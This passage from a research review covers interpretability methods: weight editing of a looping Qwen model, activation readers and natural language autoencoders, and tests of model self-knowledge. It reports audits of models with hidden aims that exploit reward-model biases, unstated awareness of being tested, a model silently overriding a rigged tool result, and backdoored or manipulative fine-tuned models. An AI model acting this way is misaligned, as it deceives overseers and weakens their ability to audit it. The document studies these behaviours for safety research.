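where v is the velocity. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so this unit outputs almost exactly 1 for a velocity of 0.01 and −1 for a velocity of −0.01. The repaired network then pushes in whichever direction the car is moving, which is a textbook solution. Four of the five repairs disconnected the units that training had produced.

When Astra writes a network from scratch, it also translates an algorithm into weights, unlike the hypernetworks described earlier, which learn to generate weights from training examples. Its Breakout network scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for one that Takehi and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. Networks written this way are unusually easy to read, as the compiled RASP programs were. In Goworek and colleagues' replication, two models independently translated the Breakout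 network back into Python, and both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. There is no comparable result yet for a trained network.

### Fixing a looping language model

The most widely reported result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats the same lines until it reaches its output limit. It scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra raised the score to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights.

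Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt already mentioned looping as a possible issue, so Astra didn't find the problem by reading the weights as text. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructs Astra's steps from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, with productive reasoning in one text of each pair and a loop in the other, and ran Qwen on all eight. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u that appears when Qwen loops.

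Astra then edited the last matrix of the feed-forward block in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of this matrix is a vector that the block can add to the residual stream. The edit changes its component along u:

w → w − α(u · w)u.

If a column's component along u is 0.2, then α = 1 removes it and α = 6 changes it to −1.0, so the column pushes the model away from looping. Astra chose α = 6 for 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. On practice problems, the edit raised the score from about 9% to 55%, while an edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%.

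Wang and colleagues show that the edit is a form of activation steering, an established technique that adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under a set of constraints. The last two rows of the table come from Kundu's version of the experiment, in which the prompt did not mention looping.

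| Edit | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit, original measurement | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Astra's edit, measured again by Barry | 7.0% | 50.9% |
| Linear program, with no language model involved | 7.0% | 47.8% |
| Claude's best edit | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Only the temperature-like part of Claude's edits | 6.7% | 20.9–22.1% |

Claude took a different route from Astra. It left the looping direction alone and changed the model's output. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and chooses each token with a probability proportional to

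exp(z / T),

where the temperature T is a setting that the user picks. Claude multiplied the scores by a factor s below 1, by editing a layer just before the output. This has the same effect as raising the temperature to T / s. Suppose one token's score is 3 points above another's. At the temperature of 0.6 used in the test, the model prefers the first token by about 148 to 1. With s = 0.6, the effective temperature is 1 and the preference falls to about 20 to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore appear more often, which helps the model break out of a loop.

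Kundu tested this part of the edit separately. It accounts for about 15 of the 45 to 51 points that Claude's three edits gained, and for nearly all of the improvement on a test of following instructions. Users could get much of this gain without changing the weights, since the unedited model scored 19.6% in a single run at temperature 1. Claude's edits also changed the scores of the token "Wait", which often starts another round of reasoning, and the token that marks the end of the reasoning.

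These edits let Qwen finish answers it could already work out, but none taught it new mathematics. Attempts in both studies to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, did not raise its MATH-500 score by even one percentage point.

### Why a model can't read itself this way

None of these readers received its own weights, and printed text makes this impossible for any useful model. Kundu measured the length of printed weights with Claude's token counter. A weight with three decimal places takes 4.63 tokens on average. Printing thousandths as whole numbers, so that 0.125 becomes 125, reduces this to 2.63. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 752,393,024 weights, so printing all of them would take

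752,393,024 × 2.63 ≈ 2 billion tokens.

A prompt of a million tokens would hold about 380,000 of these weights, or 0.05% of the model. At the price Kundu paid, $4 per million tokens, reading the whole model once would cost about $7,900. Rounding more coarsely barely helps, because a number with two decimal places takes almost as many tokens as one with three.

A larger model could in principle read a small model printed as text, but it would have even more weights of its own. A model with N weights needs room for about 2.6N tokens to read itself this way, and even a format with one token per weight would take N tokens. Inserting weights as vectors is much more compact. The longest prompt that Llama-3.1-8B accepts could hold 6.7% of its weights as vectors, but only about 0.0006% as printed text.

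Python code avoids the limit because the weights stay outside the prompt and the model reads only the code's output. A model can therefore use code to read its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies models that edit their own weights and models that repair a damaged copy of themselves.

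## Feeding activations back in to be described

An activation vector fits into a single position in a prompt, whereas a model's weights, printed as text, would fill the prompt thousands of times over. Because a transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, an experimenter can save the vector at one token of one run, insert it into a second run of the same model, and ask for a description in words. The model can thus describe its own activations without further training.

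An experimenter runs a model on a sentence saying that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on March 9, 2002, and saves the residual stream at the last token. The experimenter then gives the model a second prompt, "What does X describe?", and replaces the vector for "X" with the saved one. The model answers as it would any other question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) uses this sentence about Reiner to illustrate two typical failures. The answer can be too vague, mentioning only that an awards ceremony took place, or it can be fluent and specific but give the wrong date or host.

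Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced this technique in 2024 as Patchscopes, and Chen, Vondrick and Mao published a similar one, SelfIE, the same year. Without training, the technique rarely works well. One likely reason is that a vector from a late layer is unlike anything the reader's first layers normally receive.

### Readers trained on questions and answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the model to read the model's activations, a task they called LatentQA. Their labels come from conversations in which the experimenter knows what the model was told to do. In one example, the user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The fine-tuned copy receives activations from the conversation and must describe how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics, and training makes that answer more likely.

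*Activation Oracles* extends the training to about a million examples. These include the LatentQA conversations and yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the reader predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. This task needs no human labels, so it can use any text. Training changes only a LoRA adapter on a copy of the target, and takes about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

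One test uses 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The experimenter asks one of these target models for the word, and it gives a harmless reply. The activations from this exchange go into the oracle's prompt with a direct question about the secret. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. When the secret was an encoded instruction that the target was following, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model during training.

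Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, objected that such a reader may only recover the input text and answer from that. To test this, they fine-tuned target models on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. The name doesn't reveal the person's favourite food, so recovering the text doesn't help. LatentQA readers hardly beat chance. In a similar test in *Activation Oracles*, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained readers, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models got more than 80% right when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what these models had learned.

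*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) agrees that text recovery makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes training on better conversations, feeding in activations from several layers and tokens at once, and injecting the vectors more strongly.

Zhao and colleagues instead aim to recover the source text. Their reader, AVPO, reconstructs it as well as it can, and a separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. They compared AVPO with the other methods on texts of up to 64 tokens, giving every reader a single vector from Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were about either the gist of a text or a detail. A judge model scored the answers, and the scores are shown here out of 100.

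| Method | Reader | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | The target itself | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| SelfIE | The target itself | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Activation oracle | Fine-tuned copy | 38.0 | 46.5 |
| LatentQA | Fine-tuned copy | 42.2 | 52.7 |
| AVPO | A smaller, different model | 62.5 | 62.3 |

Training clearly matters a lot, but AVPO's lead may be inflated, because the judge also supplied its training rewards. The difference in invented details is more striking. Given vectors from one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the activation oracle made up the patient's name in 99% of cases, LatentQA in 90%, and AVPO in 10%. AVPO gave the right name in only 3%, so it mostly left the name out. A single vector probably contains too little information to recover most names, and readers trained to answer questions have learned to answer anyway.

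### A small adapter on a frozen model

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, leave all of the model's weights unchanged and train only a small correction to the inserted vector v:

v → av + b.

Here a is a single number and b is a vector the same length as v, so for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, training sets only 4,097 parameters.

The labels are short descriptions of concepts found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a large learned collection. With the correction, a model with about 70 billion weights wrote descriptions that scored 71% on a test of label quality, while the descriptions used for training scored 63%. In another test, the correct topic came first in 94% of cases with the correction and 1% without it.

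The vector b alone accounts for 85% of the improvement. It is the same for every input, so it can't contain information about any particular activation. Like the single list of numbers that made Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tuned models describe themselves more often, b seems to bring out an ability the model already has.

### Natural language autoencoders

Question-answering readers depend on examples with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that scores descriptions without such answers. It trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In this natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form of the activation is a text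 of fewer than 500 tokens.

Both models start as copies of the target, which stays frozen. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z and outputs a vector R(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two vectors,

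L = E ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it has to pick one word at a time and gradients can't pass back through the text. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Both models are trained only to make the reconstruction more accurate.

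The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / L₀,

where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagines what a language model reading a given text would be "thinking about". They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The NLAs explain about 30–40% of the variance after fine-tuning on the summaries, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs for a model with 27 billion weights.

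An experimenter can also edit an explanation and test how the edit affects the target model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of that line, the explanation already mentioned "rabbit" as the rhyme for the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a scaled version of the difference to the running model. About half the time, the couplet then ended in a rhyme from the edited text.

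### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

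In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that result rather than the tool's. A separate method, which traces how earlier internal signals contribute to an output, supported this account.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and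 below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed use of their data.

These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model holds a belief. If each response gets 50 explanations, and one explanation in 1,000 is an independent false alarm, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. The rates changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, or added to the activations a direction associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same changes. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the rates are linked to test-like conditions than that the model believes it is being tested.

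Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden aim. This model exploits supposed biases of reward models, as does the sycophant whose habits introspection adapters found without finding the purpose behind them. An investigator succeeded only if it found this purpose behind the model's habits. Without access to the training data, investigators succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic. The NLA started as a copy of the test model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the hidden aim. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never the reward model.

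### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the input text. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentions. Broad claims are more reliable. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about other details.

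More training improved the reconstruction but left the share of false claims roughly flat. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. They found repetition more useful, because claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more often true. They recommend looking for themes and then checking them by other means.

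Auditors care most about claims about what the model is planning or suspecting. There is no record to check these claims against, whereas anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't prove a true description

A perfect NLA would convert every activation to text and back unchanged, so every activation would be a fixed point. The copying networks described earlier also returned their weights unchanged, but they represented nothing about themselves. Passing an activation through a short text is much harder than copying it, but the text only has to let the reconstructor recover the activation.

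Suppose the verbalizer writes "cats" for activations from legal texts and "dogs" for activations from medical ones. A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to turn "cats" back into a typical legal activation. The two models then use these words as a private code, so the reconstruction score is good even though both descriptions are false.

The verbalizer can also add false details without losing reward. For example, if the reconstructor responds to "Korean dynasty" but not to the king's name, the verbalizer can write any king's name. Šekrst and Geld extend this argument to explanations of purpose. An explanation might describe a state as responding to words like "sorry", and also as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first description is enough to rebuild the activation, the second, which is meant to explain the model's behaviour, could be false without affecting the score.

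### Tests since publication

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewording explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording, but they made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did find codes in small NLAs trained on artificial texts. The texts filled slots in a fixed template, so Dingeto knew which claims were true. In all five runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false claims. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output. For slots with a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This test is stronger than rewording because a code that lies in the choice of facts can survive a paraphrase;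 in the example above, "felines" might work as well as "cats".

Dingeto also tested a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one specific claim in the text at a time. The reconstruction scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 changes clearly reduced that score. The test misses some cases where the reconstruction does depend on the claim, so 2% is a lower bound. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it reflects the gist of the text and hardly any of the specifics.

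*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about a published NLA by using its reconstructor as a judge. The judge chose the explanation of the right activation over that of another activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the same explanation with one claim changed, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance given 35 explanations and a standard error of 6.7 points. Rewording the explanations made little difference, so a code in the wording is an unlikely cause.

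The 60.2% is hard to interpret, though, because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true and the changed one false. Many specific claims in NLA explanations are false, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims, and no judge could have got those right.

The starting summaries have a lasting influence too. An NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained on normal summaries. A judge model rated the first NLA's claims as 0.7% true on average and the second's as 7.6%. Both figures are far below those for the Opus 4.6 NLA, so a better NLA might be less sensitive to its starting summaries. But the near-equal reconstruction scores show that such a score is a poor measure of whether the explanations are true. In the same experiments,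 reinforcement learning quickly removed a fixed, irrelevant sentence from the explanations, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstruction.

The best evidence against these criticisms comes from editing explanations. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to the activations, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so it did more than promote a word. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words identify a state that affects behaviour, but argue that this state could be a record of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards. They also point out that checking explanations by other methods helps least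 with hidden aims, because there may be no independent way to check those in a production model.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the network that reads its activations. Extra training keeps chosen facts in a form that a simple linear formula can recover from the activations, so an auditor can check the NLA's claims against the formula's output. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a newly trained verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly 44–46% of the time, compared with almost never for the control. The method covers only content the developer chose in advance, so it wouldn't help with an aim the developer didn't expect.

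### One run or every input

Activations come from a single run, so unlike weights, they may contain no sign of a hidden trigger missing from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to put its trigger into words even when the activations contain it. But most weight readers handle only fine-tuning updates, while an NLA can describe states of the whole model, including those that come from its original training.

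Describing activations is also slow. It takes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider roughly the practical limit.

Subtracting activations has some of the advantages of both approaches. The experimenter runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and gives the reader the difference, which shows how the weight update changed that run. In *Activation Oracles*, such differences were enough to reveal that a model had learned to give risky financial advice, even though the text had nothing to do with finance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the differences for models with a secret word and recovered the word for most of them. The NLAs had been trained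 for the original model, so an auditor may not need a new one for every fine-tuned version. Narrow fine-tuning evidently leaves traces even on unrelated inputs, so the choice of text matters less for such models, except perhaps when the behaviour depends on a rare trigger.

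## Testing whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

To test for privileged access, experimenters compare a model with an outsider. They take a target model M₁ and a second model M₂ of similar ability, train both on the same facts about M₁, and ask both new questions about M₁. The measure of privileged access is

(accuracy of M₁ about M₁) − (accuracy of M₂ about M₁).

They also swap the roles, because a gap in one direction could simply mean that M₁ is the more capable model.

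*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, reports two results that show why accuracy alone is not enough. In both, the target is Llama 3.1 70B and the outsider is GPT-4o.

| What the models predict about Llama | Llama | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of its short answers, such as the second letter | 48.5% | 31.8% | +16.7 points |
| Whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" will sway its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% | −2.0 points |

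The evidence for privileged access is in the first row, even though Llama is wrong about half the time there. Llama is right much more often in the second row, but an outsider can learn the same thing from examples.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the response it would give. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the response or any reasoning. The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the question and simply complete the prompt.

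The models trained on 30,000 such questions, and the test prompts came from other datasets. Training slightly changed how the target answered, so the outsider learned from the trained target's answers, which gave the outsider a small advantage. Even so, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own answers better than the other model did. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. For GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the gap was 0.8 points. More examples did not help the outsider much, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

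Each training example gave only the target's most likely answer, but the trained models' predictions also reflected the less likely ones. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" at that rate. Llama's average deviation from the true rates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own answers, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although it had never trained on questions about the new behaviour.

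Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the response internally and then using it to predict the property. This would explain why they fail when the response is long. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. The training also did not clearly improve performance on tests of self-knowledge less like the training task, such as coordinating with a copy of the same model.

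Self-simulation would be a limited kind of self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, which is computation about the process that produces an answer. A model that simulates itself could have privileged access without second-order computation, because it only runs its usual process and reads the result.

### Explaining one's own computations

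In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues applied the test to a model's internal workings. The self-explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the frozen target. In one task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer must predict the target's answer without the hint. In another, the experimenters take the activations from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" and insert them while the target processes "Paris is the capital of". The explainer receives these activations and must predict the new output. The table gives the share of completely correct explanations.

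| Task | Target | Copy of the target | The other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |

The copy did better in every comparison, and untrained models got fewer than one in ten right. But the copy of Qwen barely needed the activations. Without them, it still got 59.9% right on the second task, more than Llama got with them. It could apparently work out most of the answers from the prompt alone, as one would expect if it was running a version of the target's computation.

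The hint result conflicts with the second row of the first table, where Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out the conflict and adds another negative result. It used prompts from real conversations and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model also trained on the same kind of claims about the other. Both improved a lot, but the outsider did as well as the target each time. One possible reason is that replies in ordinary conversations are often too long to simulate, but this doesn't explain the earlier null result, where the answers were short.

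### The effect of similarity

The outsiders in these experiments differ from the target in many ways, so the target may win because it is most similar to itself, even if it has no special access. Li, Guo and colleagues' third task allows a closer look at this possibility. The explainer receives a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream and describes the inputs that activate it. A judge model scores descriptions of single features, while descriptions of whole activations are scored by how well they predict where the activation is strong.

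| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a trained translation between the models | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The copy beats unrelated and much larger models, but its near relatives do about as well. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, the instruction-tuned version of the same model did much better than the copy, scoring 57.1 compared with 43.5. Llama scored 34.5. These results show that a reader similar to the target has an advantage, which is useful for interpretability, but they don't show that the target itself has a special one.

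The same problem affects two other kinds of positive evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of different families that had given the same answer. A model from the same family might have explained the answer equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, counts the success of activation readers as less direct evidence for privileged access, but the best-known readers are copies of the models they read.

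Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured similarity and controlled for it. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's actual preference for the first sentence is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. If the first sentence is 20 times as probable as the second, the preference is about 3. They also asked each model which sentence was better English and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. A model with privileged access should have stated preferences that match its own actual preferences better than those of a near-twin. Some of the models differed only in their random starting weights, so the study had near-twins.

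The models answered the grammar questions well, but their stated preferences correlated weakly with their actual ones, never above 0.25. Once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity between models, a model's statements matched its own preferences no better than they matched other models' preferences. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result, even for random strings of words where no answer is correct.

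They suggest that unmeasured similarity could also explain part of the advantage in *Looking Inward*, which had no near-twin among its outsiders. But their own models weren't trained on the task, and the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before training, so both results could be right. A stronger test would train a near-twin of the target to predict the target's answers.

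### Reporting habits learned in fine-tuning

A model can also describe habits it gained from fine-tuning, without an adapter to describe them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which the risky gamble was always chosen but never called risky. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models learned to write insecure code and said so when asked, and others learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word. Betley and colleagues call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

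A small change to a model is enough to produce such reports. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments with open models. They also replaced the adapter with a single trained vector added to the model's activations.

| Share of answers that report the habit | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One vector |
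|---|---|---|---|
| Takes risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writes insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Wants the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Wants the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The vectors are specific to each habit. The risk-taking vectors led to reports of insecure code in only about 20% of answers, and the insecure-code vectors led to reports of risk-taking in about 10%.

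Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the adapter often acts like a fixed vector. They trained Gemma 3 12B to make risky or safe choices using an adapter in one layer, and recorded what the adapter added to the activations at 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the additions lay along one line. For the model trained to choose safely, the logit lens linked this direction to words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

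This suggests a simpler explanation of the self-reports. Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction that stands for risk, whatever the input. The model then favours gambles, and when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" it also favours the word "risk". Both behaviours have the same cause, so the model can report a preference for risk without observing its own choices. The reports are also weak evidence of privileged access because anyone who read the training examples could give the same description.

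A report of a hidden trigger would be harder to explain in this way. Betley and colleagues found that some models could report having a backdoor, but Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their models responded to the trigger almost perfectly on new examples, but they did worse than the original model on questions about whether they had a backdoor.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

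Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences. They invented rules for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, buys condos. Every option has five attributes, and a random weight between −100 and 100 sets how much the character values each one. (These weights describe preferences and are not weights of the network.) The character picks the option with the higher score,

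w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's values on the five attributes. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 60 and ceiling height −40, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 48 − 36 = 12, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 30 − 8 = 22. Macbeth therefore buys the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the numbers. Plunkett and colleagues then estimated from new choices which weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state them. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and stated weights.

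| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to state other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

General knowledge about condos can't explain the second row, because the original models had the same knowledge and their guesses were nearly useless. The extra training also helped with preferences that nobody had implanted. For new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 with GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 with GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence, because the models could guess many of these answers from common sense, and the training may have made them better at guessing.

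The experiment had no outsider for comparison. A different model that saw the same choices might have estimated the weights equally well, as a standard statistical method did for Plunkett and colleagues. They acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences. The model would then be recalling a fact about itself, and its report could stay the same even if its decision process changed.

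### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a report depends on the model's current internal state by changing that state. To get a vector v for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The experiment adds this vector to the residual stream,

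h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that researchers may inject thoughts into the model and asks whether it detects one. The model that answers is the target itself, running with the injection.

A judge model counts a reply as a success only if it is coherent, names the concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Models that hadn't been trained to act as chatbots gave frequent false alarms and had no net success.

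In many failed trials, the injection affects the model, but the model doesn't report it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it did not detect any thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

To test whether the vectors just make the model say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and they did not have that effect. Lindsey also let the model pick any concept to discuss after saying no, in case it was claiming detections in order to talk about the injected concept. Its success rate was still 18%. The results did depend on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

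In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of Opus 4.1's earlier replies and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference came from the activations.

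### Detecting a change without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the injections in open Qwen and Llama models, with 821 concepts and nearly 88,000 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarizes that paper's main result, which is that models can often detect that something is wrong but then name the wrong concept. This fits Lindsey's finding that Opus 4.1 noticed strong random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and that the words it claimed to notice for vectors without a known meaning, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. Detecting an unusual state is thus partly separate from knowing what it represents.

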